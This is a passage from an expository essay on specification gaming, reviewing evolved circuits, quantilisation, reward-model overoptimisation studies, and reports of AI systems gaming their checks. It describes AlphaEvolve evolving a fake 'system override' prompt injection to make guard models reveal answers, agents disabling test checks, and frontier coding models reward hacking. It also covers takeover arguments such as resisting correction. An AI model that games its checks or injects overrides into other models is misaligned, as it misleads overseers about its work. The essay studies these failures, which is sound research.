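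Other patches worked, including Thompson's calibration constants, the settling time that Sims gave his creatures, and the glitch penalty in the four-chip experiment.

The successful patches mostly corrected the measurement. Thompson's constants removed an error that affected every circuit, and the glitch penalty counted what he and Layzell wanted to avoid. Layzell's minimum, by contrast, excluded one source of stray signals, but the circuit was required to generate its own signal. He could have tested whether it did by shielding the board or turning off the PCs, though either would have complicated the experiment.

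Krcah replaced the height of the centre of gravity with the height of the lowest block, and still got an unwanted result. The new measure was a better test of jumping, but a creature could raise its lowest block without jumping. A patch seems to work when the intended behaviour is the easiest remaining way to score well, which can be hard to know before running the search again.

We can't infer from these cases how often patches succeed. Experimenters usually stop when they get what they want, so the last patch in a published account tends to have worked, and abandoned projects are rarely published. A simple search may also miss a remaining loophole. Arbital says the problem is much less severe for less advanced systems and warns that early patches could therefore give people false confidence.

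### Searching less hard

Designers can also keep the same score but optimize it less, most easily by stopping the search early. This helps if the unwanted solutions take longer to find than the wanted ones, but often they don't. Feldt's search almost immediately found aircraft controllers that exploited the overflow, and in the sorting example, the best first move is to delete the 3.

A search can also accept any candidate whose score is good enough. An empty list and a sorted one both pass this test, so the search returns whichever it reaches first. Arbital describes a further difficulty with the cauldron. Suppose the agent gets 1 point if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. More water adds no points, but the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron.

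If the agent instead accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, it no longer has a reason to prefer the extreme plan. But that plan is still acceptable, and some other part of the program might select it, for instance because it takes less disk space to describe.

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, a method that limits how far a search can move from choices people already trust. It starts with a trusted distribution, such as the designs competent engineers would produce, each weighted by how likely they are to produce it. The method ranks these designs by score, takes the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

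Let g(x) be the trusted probability of candidate x, and c(x) its cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Since the top fraction has a total probability of q, each candidate in it becomes 1/q times as likely as before. The expected cost is therefore:

sum over the top fraction of (g(x)/q) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · (sum over all candidates of g(x) · c(x))

The sum on the right is the expected cost of choosing directly from the trusted distribution, so quantilisation multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q, even if the costs are unknown. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee for every possible cost has a higher expected score. The guarantee limits how much more likely any candidate can become, and the quantiliser raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring candidates to that limit.

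Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of programmers' attempts to repair a sorting program would make it return an empty list, and that 5 percent of their attempts pass every test. A quantiliser with q = 5 percent, which picks at random from the top-scoring 5 percent of such attempts, would choose an empty-list repair at most once in 500 runs. If the score also rewarded speed, the empty-list repairs would rank first, and a quantiliser with q = 1 in 10,000 would choose one every time. The bound would still hold, but it would be 100 percent and so offer no protection.

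The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- No cost is negative, so leaving candidates out of the sum cannot raise it.
- The trusted distribution really does have a low expected cost, and the quantiliser can sample from it accurately.
- The cost of a candidate doesn't depend on how it was chosen. A design that is harmless when one engineer uses it occasionally might be harmful if a machine used it everywhere.
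- The bound applies to each choice separately. Over a thousand choices, the expected costs add up.

If a program draws 260 random strings of 64 bits and keeps the best, no string becomes more than 260 times as likely as it was under random guessing. Hill climbing has no such limit, because each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next and the effects of selection multiply. A hill climber that earns a point for each 1 reliably finds the string of all 1s in about 260 evaluations. A single random guess would pick that string with a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10^19.

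For the same reason, quantilisation loses much of what makes local search useful. It can pick the better designs from those engineers might plausibly produce, but it would almost never return the tone circuit unless engineers already had a reasonable chance of proposing it.

### Inspecting the result

People can also examine a solution before they use it. Layzell discovered the radio by looking at its output on an oscilloscope, and anyone who ran GenProg's repaired program would have noticed the empty list. Such checks take little effort and catch many of the unwanted results described so far. They are less reliable when the result looks right, as it did with the tone circuit.

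In their 1999 analysis, Thompson and Layzell considered a fault that brief tests are unlikely to reveal. Even a simple circuit with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, even if its surroundings stay the same. Testing every candidate for days would have made the search far too slow. They could largely rule this fault out because the loops that process the input reset on every pulse. With the 1-kilohertz tone, the loops reset a thousand times a second, so an irregularity in them has very little time to build up. The argument doesn't cover slow changes in the chip itself, such as ageing.

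A partial analysis like this works when the engineer has a specific question. The logic diagram was enough to determine whether the loops could carry an error from one pulse to the next, but not to explain how the circuit worked. Thompson and Layzell also pointed out that knowing how a circuit might fail makes it easier to add a simple safeguard, such as a second circuit that detects the failure and resets the first. But somebody has to think of the failure before asking about it, and the analysis took months, much longer than the search itself.

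## Do stronger optimisers find more unanticipated solutions?

Thompson's genetic algorithm tested about 250,000 circuits, made its changes at random and used no knowledge of electronics. A search can be stronger than this by testing more candidates, proposing better ones, or having a better model of the world, including the people who wrote the test and the mistakes they probably made.

The effect of running more trials depends on whether unanticipated solutions outscore the intended ones or only tie with them. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 exploits a gap in the score, and a program draws candidates at random and keeps the best. If the exploits outscore every intended solution, the program returns one about 1 percent of the time with 100 draws, 63 percent of the time with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000. But an exploit may only tie with the intended solutions, as GenProg's empty list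 ties with a sorted one. If the program then picks among ties at random, the share of results with a perfect score that are exploits stays the same however many candidates it draws.

### More trials against a learned score

The best measurements of the effect of extra trials come from research on training chatbots. Nobody can write down a fitness function for a good answer, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences. They then optimise the chatbot's answers to score highly on the reward model. The reward model is imperfect, so with too much optimisation the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

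Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation without collecting huge numbers of human opinions. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters chose between pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these choices, optimised answers against a proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

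They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, which is zero if every answer is as likely as before. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R, measured from its starting value, follows these formulas:

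R = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n

R = d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. With best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost by d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Reaching that point takes many draws, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at 100 answers, losing the whole gain would take about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The task, the proxy and the gold model stay the same as n grows, so the extra selection must cause the fall in the gold score.

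Ordinary random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected share of any gain that is real is:

variance of the gold score / (variance of the gold score + variance of the noise)

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of the gain in proxy score is real and half is luck. True quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. For it to fall, the proxy must make errors of some other kind, perhaps larger ones on unusual answers.

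The gold scores of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to over-optimise faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more than larger ones on simple features such as answer length.

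Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the true quality of the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that:

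expected gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, optimising harder cannot produce better answers, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick them out.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. As the amount of data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score reached closely followed the square root of ln M. That 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of ln M by a factor of only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, ln M itself fitted about as well.

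These experiments measure how good the answers were, not whether the designers had thought of that kind of answer. A falling gold score is evidence of specification gaming, but the gaming could be a familiar exploit, such as giving long-winded answers.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Two searches can reach similar scores on the same reward and still differ in how often they game it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy, which is closer to hill climbing. Their version makes 30 copies of a language model, adds small random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

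new weights = old weights + α · (average over the copies of score × noise)

Here α sets the size of the step, and each copy's score counts relative to the average.

One experiment rewarded short answers. The reward depended only on length and was highest when an answer had as many characters as the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red", so any three characters would earn the highest reward.

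In one experiment, researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with an evolution strategy. GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. With no penalty or a very small one, the GRPO-trained model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Larger penalties prevented this. The model trained with the evolution strategy never produced such strings, even without a penalty, although its average reward was about as high.

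Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy is less prone to exploits because it favours regions of weights where most of the noisy copies do well. An exploit that works only for very particular weights would fail in most copies. Thompson's four-chip experiment used a similar idea, since a circuit fitted to one chip scored badly on the others. By this reasoning, the strategy would not screen out an exploit that survives small changes to the weights. Qiu and colleagues say they still lack direct evidence for their explanation.

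The result comes from one model and one reward, with four runs per setting. If the evolution strategy gamed the reward in a quarter of its runs, a set of eight runs would still include no such case about 10 percent of the time. It is also unclear whether the evolution strategy was the weaker optimiser. On an arithmetic puzzle, it raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 18 to 21 for the reinforcement learning methods.

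### When a language model writes the changes

Most of the changes a hill climber tries do harm or nothing. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write the changes instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes it as local search among computer programs. Usually, each program is itself a search method, with a limited time to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

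A team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them and matched the best known result in 36. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a 64 by 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had failed. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, after the team gave it a hint that the best arrangement was probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge.

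The team also varied the language model while keeping the problem and the scoring fixed. On an easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record at the lowest cost. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only the most capable models sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheaper one, perhaps because its weaker suggestions added variety. Better proposals did make it possible to find new solutions, but the comparison didn't cover how often each model exploited the scoring.

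The mathematician Terence Tao, a member of the AlphaEvolve team, writes in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the code that checked its answers. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, where the differences in distance were too small for the checker to detect. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or scores that assume the worst about any rounding error.

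In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had been given each function and told not to reveal it. The evolved programs phrased their questions so that the model revealed the function in its reply. The team then restricted the replies to yes or no.

The most detailed example is a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which, and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

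Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should logically win $110 every time. The strategy is to ask a guard what he would say if asked where the money is, which makes even the liar give the right answer. But the cheap models often mishandled the question, so the strategy earned only $83. The search then improved the wording.

| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked the logically correct question | $83 |
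| Asked it in clearer words | $93 to $94 |
| Presented it as an objective fact-check | $96 |
| Told the guard to answer as the truthful one | $98 |
| Claimed that a system error required a truthful answer | $103 |
| Claimed that a system override had cancelled the guard's role | $110 |

Each version scored a little better than the one before, so ordinary hill climbing led from a legitimate solution to a trick. The team had wanted good logical questions, but AlphaEvolve ended with a prompt injection, which is text that gets a language model to ignore its instructions. Random changes to the text would almost never have produced a convincing fake system message. AlphaEvolve's language model could write one because it had already learned how such attacks work.

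Other exploits need no such knowledge. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which combines evolutionary search with language models to write faster code for graphics chips. Sakana claimed this code ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Import AI (2025) reports that an outside user then found that some of the programs used a flaw in the test's memory handling to avoid the check for correct results. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The GenProg-style search that deleted the files of correct answers had similarly disabled its own test, using only random edits.

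### A counterexample that brute force would have missed

Better proposals can also lead to welcome surprises. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

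In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had found a counterexample using the company's language model Fable 5. It takes three numbers x, y and z. If u stands for 1 + xy, the three outputs are:

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

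2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some calculus can check both facts. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle.

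Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao points out that the determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must be zero. Three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. He calls it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Hill climbing would have had trouble too. If it scored maps by how many of the determinant's coefficients were zero, the identity map, which leaves every point where it is, would get a perfect score without being a counterexample.

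Mathematicians have since explained most of the construction. It comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three different linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one of the later steps.

Mathematicians had always known that a counterexample might exist, but they had not anticipated this kind of map. Experts could recognise it as a solution as soon as they saw it, unlike the tone circuit. The case is weaker evidence about search, because Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Tao's post explains why the map works but not how Fable reached it.

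### Larger agents with the same score

Researchers can also hold the score fixed and make the agent more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) did this in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine deliberately imperfect rewards, trained neural networks of different sizes on each, and evaluated the networks by the intended reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

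For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while those with larger networks stayed stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second if the car doesn't merge, and all 21 travel at 25 if it does. Although the stopped car never finishes its journey, keeping it on the ramp raises the average speed from 25 to about 28.6 metres per second.

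The other four rewards did not cause this harm. One of them rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true measure was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of behaviours an agent can effectively search, so using a larger network partly means searching a larger space. A small network may merge only because it cannot learn the more complicated policy of stopping the car at the right time. Their results show that greater capability can cause an agent to game a fixed score, but they cover only nine hand-picked rewards, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

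### Do newer language models game tests more?

Today's language models can draw on extensive knowledge of how people write tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a model, labelled DS-V41F, that reasoned about how programming tests are usually built. Such tests often use an old version of a real project and require a fix that its programmers have since made, so the model inferred that the real fix might still be in the project's stored history. A hill climber could not have made that inference, though it might have found the file by chance.

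*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score much more often on some tasks than on others. It did so in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST. On another set, RE-Bench, gaming was more than 43 times as common, at about 30 percent of runs, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that being able to read the whole scoring program may have helped o3 on RE-Bench. But those tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different, so the comparison does not hold the task or the scoring fixed.

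Several studies have given different models the same tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) observed explicit gaming by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by these two and Google's Gemini CLI. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used programming tasks altered so that models could pass the tests only by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more.

Greater capability could reduce gaming, since a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat, but *ImpossibleBench* leaves out this effect. *Coding or Cheating?* gave eight models the same twenty programming tasks, three times each. More of the models tended to try cheating on the harder tasks, and the two tasks with no attempts were among those with the most consistent scores. A more capable model might therefore cheat less on a given set of tasks simply because it finds more of them easy.

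The evidence on successive models is mixed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of tasks and compared models only on tasks that all of them had appeared to pass. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, gaming became more common from one release to the next, with some exceptions. Access to a project's history and to the internet was not standardised, so the paper treats the rise as a description of these releases, not a fixed property of the models.

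But other studies found little or no gaming in some capable models. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the gaming that users had reported in earlier ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and recorded how often models used them and how often they won without them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined little gaming with many honest wins, so greater skill did not always come with more gaming. A model's behaviour with one kind of loophole also didn't predict its behaviour with another, which may partly explain why the studies disagree.

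Testing every model on the same tasks doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because a newer model may differ from its predecessor in size, training data and whether its developers trained it not to cheat. Changing only the network's size comes closer. A model can also identify a loophole without exploiting it, whereas a hill climber that finds one will use it, because it keeps any change that scores at least as well as its current solution.

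In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks for AI agents and found that leading models could game 323 of them (16 percent) when given only the task description.

Such gaps matter more when developers use the same tasks for training, because the score then determines which behaviour the model learns. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which a model's score on a programming test jumped by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. The developers became suspicious because the model had not improved on other tests, and they soon found the loophole.

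## What follows for AI systems more capable than their designers?

Poolside's developers found their loophole because one score looked wrong to them and because, once they looked, they could understand what the model had done. The designers of a system that is better than they are at finding options may have neither advantage. Several writers on AI safety have used the evolved circuits to argue for caution about such systems. In outline, the argument runs:

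1. Simple searches, which know nothing about the task beyond a score, already find high-scoring options that their designers had not considered.
2. Stronger searches cover more options.
3. Most real settings are rich domains, where designers can neither list the options nor work out a limit on what they could achieve.
4. So the designers of a highly capable system should not rely on having foreseen the option that scores best.

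The conclusion is advice about what to rely on, not a prediction that the system will do anything harmful. Anyone arguing that the system is dangerous must add that the overlooked option is likely to be bad and that the system will find it and act on it.

### The evolved radio in arguments about superintelligence

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) opens its discussion of reliable design with Layzell's makeshift radio. The paper is the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later retitled it *Agent Foundations*. Like Bird and Layzell, Soares and Fallenstein point out that a simplified simulation would not have produced the radio. They conclude that good behaviour in tests is not enough for a system that learns and acts in the real world. They add that a superintelligent machine, meaning one smarter than the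 best human minds in practically every field, might find plans that make the radio "look trite".

Soares and Fallenstein therefore want designers to understand exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve, and why they should expect it to succeed. They compare this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method, which works through the tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to build, but programmers can use the description to understand what their practical methods are meant to approximate. Nobody had an equivalent for general intelligence, and Soares and Fallenstein thought one should be found before generally intelligent machines were built.

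That standard is demanding, and Thompson and Layzell's analysis suggests that a weaker one is sometimes enough. They never explained how the tone circuit measured time, but they showed that errors were very unlikely to build up in its loops.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells the radio story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and according to *Surprising examples of non-human optimization* he also describes the tone circuit. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey (2014), in *what is superintelligence?*, quote his account of the radio to show what evolutionary algorithms can do. They also report his rough estimate that evolving intelligence by brute force, by repeating the evolution of nervous systems in a single year of computing, would take about 10^39 calculations per second. Another century of the usual growth in computing power would not provide that much.

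How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* goes much further, predicting that people will probably need some kind of evolutionary algorithm to build a superintelligence and warning that they may then be unable to understand or contain it. The argument in the numbered list doesn't depend on this forecast, and developers have mostly trained today's leading systems by gradient descent rather than evolutionary algorithms. The article also describes the radio's output as a reliable sine wave, but Layzell's oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly.

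The radio is good evidence that a weak search can find an option its designers missed, and that a real laboratory contains more than its occupants' description of it includes. But it isn't evidence that the *best-scoring* option was one they missed. Under Layzell's formula, a steady oscillator on target with an amplitude of 100 millivolts scores 3.1. The radio circuits put out at most 50 millivolts, so none could score more than 3.05. A stronger search that picked the best circuit from all 20 of his runs would almost certainly have picked an ordinary oscillator. Krcah's falling poles fit the argument better, since some scored nearly ten times as well as the creatures that jumped.

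None of the circuit experiments compared a weak search with a strong one on the same score, so the claim about stronger searches needs other evidence. The claim is true by definition if "stronger" means covering more options. But a search can also become stronger by more reliably finding the best of the same options, which may be the one its designers wanted. The experiments with larger networks and newer language models provide more direct evidence, but their results were mixed.

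### Options considered and options searched

Yudkowsky gives a semi-formal statement of the unforeseen maximum. Let Π_N be the set of options that the designers considered and Π_M the set that the system searches. In the simplest case Π_N is a subset of Π_M, so the system considers everything the designers did and more besides. U is the score, V is the designers' own standard of what is good, and E[U | π] is the expected score if the system takes option π. The problem then has three parts:

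- Within Π_N, the option π₁ has the highest expected score, so the designers conclude that the system will probably choose it.
- They also judge that π₁ would do good, or E[V | π₁] > E[V], so they conclude that they should build the system.
- However, Π_M contains an option π₀ that they never considered, with E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], and π₀ does much less good than π₁ or does harm.

Adding options to a set can't lower the highest score in it, so the maximum over Π_M is at least as high as the maximum over Π_N. If the designers had considered one option in a thousand, picked at random, and no two options tied, the chance that they had considered the best one would be one in a thousand. That chance would fall as the search covered more options. Real designers know something about which kinds of option work, so their chances are better than random choice would give, though nobody can say by how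 much. The mathematics also doesn't determine V for an overlooked option, which could be better than π₁ by the designers' own standard, as many evolved designs were.

Yudkowsky's example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that AI systems should have the goal of maximising their gains in compressing the data from their senses. For example, a system that learns the law of gravity can compress a long table of planetary positions by replacing most of the entries with the law and a few starting values. Schmidhuber expected this goal to motivate science and art.

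Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the system would do better with a device that encrypts long streams of 1s or 0s and later reveals the key. Encrypted data looks random, so at first the system needs about a million bits to store a million bits of it. Once it has the key, it can replace the stream with the key, a description of the cipher and an instruction to write a million 1s. That might take a few thousand bits, a saving of more than 99 percent.

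No discovery about a million bits of data can save more than a million bits, so the device comes close to the highest possible score every time. The system can also use the device again as fast as its sensors can take in data. Science scores lower because real observations contain noise that no theory can compress, and good theories take time to find. In the notation above, π₁ is doing art and science and π₀ is building the device.

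This is a thought experiment, and it applies only to a system that can obtain such a device. A less capable system might well do science, because that would be the best way available to it to compress data. Yudkowsky uses the term "context disaster" for the case where the harmful option is missing during development and becomes available later. Testing during development will then show only good behaviour. Layzell's result also depended on circumstances. In a room without computers, the search could not have produced a receiver for their signals, and no amount of testing there would have revealed the possibility.

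One remedy Yudkowsky mentions is to allow only options inside a conservative boundary the designers have approved, instead of searching as widely as possible and forbidding known bad options. This brings Π_M closer to Π_N, and would also have ruled out the tone circuit. He also mentions giving the system narrow tasks, having it imitate people, making it optimise less hard, and letting it learn its goal from people. He warns that learning the goal from people is not enough reason to relax, because a large learned goal may have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially after the system becomes more capable.

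### Surprising options need not be harmful

Many surprises in evolutionary search were welcome. Lehman and colleagues describe some as clever solutions that delighted the investigators. A designer who forbade every unforeseen option would lose those solutions along with the bad ones. Why, then, should we expect an overlooked option to be bad?

One answer is edge instantiation, Arbital's name for the tendency of the best-scoring option to lie at an extreme that looks weird to the people who chose the score. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training AI systems to recognise smiling people and then giving them the goal of making people smile, which he hoped would lead them to make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiling faces. The faces would be microscopic because the system could make more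 of them from the same amount of material.

A system that chose at random among everything that counts as a smiling face might also choose a strange one. A maximiser has a further problem, because the score favours the strange ones. Some of the evolved cases have this pattern on a small scale. For example, Sims's score put no limit on height, and his creatures grew tall.

Bostrom calls it perverse instantiation when a goal is satisfied in a way its author did not intend. The idea is much older than AI, and *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, cites genies and King Midas as earlier examples.

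Edge instantiation assumes that human values are complex. If people could write down everything they cared about in a short formula, the option that scored highest on it would be the one they wanted. Yudkowsky compares hoping to find such a formula to hoping for a 1,000-byte program that roughly reproduces the text of *Hamlet*.

This assumption is plausible for goals as broad as human happiness, but some engineering goals are simple. A multiplier only has to give the right products, however odd its layout. The harm an overlooked option can do therefore depends on how much the score leaves out and how much of that the system can affect. The multiplier search could change only the gates in a circuit diagram, so even its strangest results were harmless.

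Soares and Fallenstein also expect harm because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A highly capable agent would therefore have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to resist being corrected. The evolved circuits provide no evidence for this, since none of them made plans. Support for it has to come from reasoning about agents or from experiments on systems that can plan.

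### Would a more capable system know what its designers meant?

A hill climber has no access to its designers' intentions. GenProg could not represent the fact that an empty list is useless, whereas a modern language model would represent this without explicit instruction. The problem might therefore shrink as systems become more capable.

Arbital's discussion of edge instantiation argues that a more capable system won't necessarily do what its designers meant. It cites the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system can combine a high level of intelligence with almost any goal. Such a system may know what its designers meant, but it will act on that knowledge only if its goal gives it a reason to, and most possible goals don't unless somebody has built that reason in.

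A model can understand what its designers want and still be trained to do something else. Suppose the automatic check used in training is right on 99 percent of tasks, but on the other 1 percent it passes a trick and fails the honest answer. A model that always answers honestly scores 99 percent. A model that gives whatever the check will pass scores 100 percent, so training favours it. To get that score, the model has to identify where the check and the designers' wishes differ, which may take a very good understanding of those wishes. AlphaEvolve's fake system message was a real case in which knowledge about people's systems helped to raise a score rather than to interpret what the score was meant to measure.

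The example shows that understanding isn't sufficient, but it can still help a great deal. Changing the test was Thompson's only way to tell his genetic algorithm that he didn't want a circuit fitted to one chip. The developers of a language model can describe what they want in words, train the model to respect the purpose of a task, and ask it to look for gaps in their checks. Some capable models game tests very little. So the objection is a good one against the claim that gaming must get worse as systems improve, but it is weaker against the advice not to rely on foresight. Developers who train a model to respect their intentions still need to score how well it does so, and that score may have gaps too.

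### Fragile tricks

The tone circuit made mistakes when the laboratory windows were open, and some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron. A critic might conclude that unforeseen solutions break as soon as conditions change, so a dangerous one would probably fail before doing much damage.

The circuits were fragile mostly because the searches tested them under narrow conditions. Testing on four chips at once produced a tone circuit that was robust but still odd. A search with a good model of the world could also allow for changes it had never tested.

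Other unforeseen solutions were not fragile. An empty list passes a test for sorted order at any temperature. Fragility also does not make a design safe. If an airfield had installed one of Feldt's aircraft controllers, which scored well only because the simulator's numbers overflowed, the trick would have failed and caused an accident.

The objection does hold for exploits that depend on a detail of the test. These often fail visibly soon after someone uses the design, which gives the designers a chance to correct the score. They can rely on this only where an early failure does little harm.

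### Networks that do not aim at their reward

The argument so far treats a capable system as one that searches its options for the highest score. Alex Turner disputes that trained networks work this way in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He considers the common kind of reinforcement learning in which a network tries actions and training then adjusts its weights to make actions followed by high reward more likely. The training algorithm uses the reward, but the network need not represent it or aim at it.

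Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward than eat the pizza. He argues against the widespread expectation that training will turn very capable networks into reward optimizers.

The evolved circuits illustrate his distinction. The genetic algorithm selected the tone circuit because it scored well, but the circuit itself only responded to pulses and did not seek a high score. Training is likewise a search through possible networks, and the network it produces may or may not do any searching itself.

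Training can therefore exploit a gap in the score even if the network never aims at reward. If a model happens to write a test's expected answers straight into its program, and the program passes, training makes that behaviour more likely. But training can reinforce only what the network has tried, however well an untried exploit would have scored. For a network that acts mainly on trained habits, this considerably weakens the argument, because the network may never try the best-scoring option.

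Turner limits his claim to training methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Many systems, including AlphaGo, AlphaEvolve and chatbots that use best-of-n sampling, explicitly search for high scores while they run. A network may also learn to plan even if the method that trained it doesn't. Finding out whether such a network would plan for reward, the task or something else requires experiments on the network itself.

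### Systems that only propose plans

If the danger comes from a system acting on an option nobody foresaw, people could let it suggest options and make the decisions themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 essay about the organization now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but lets a driver who dislikes it ask for another.

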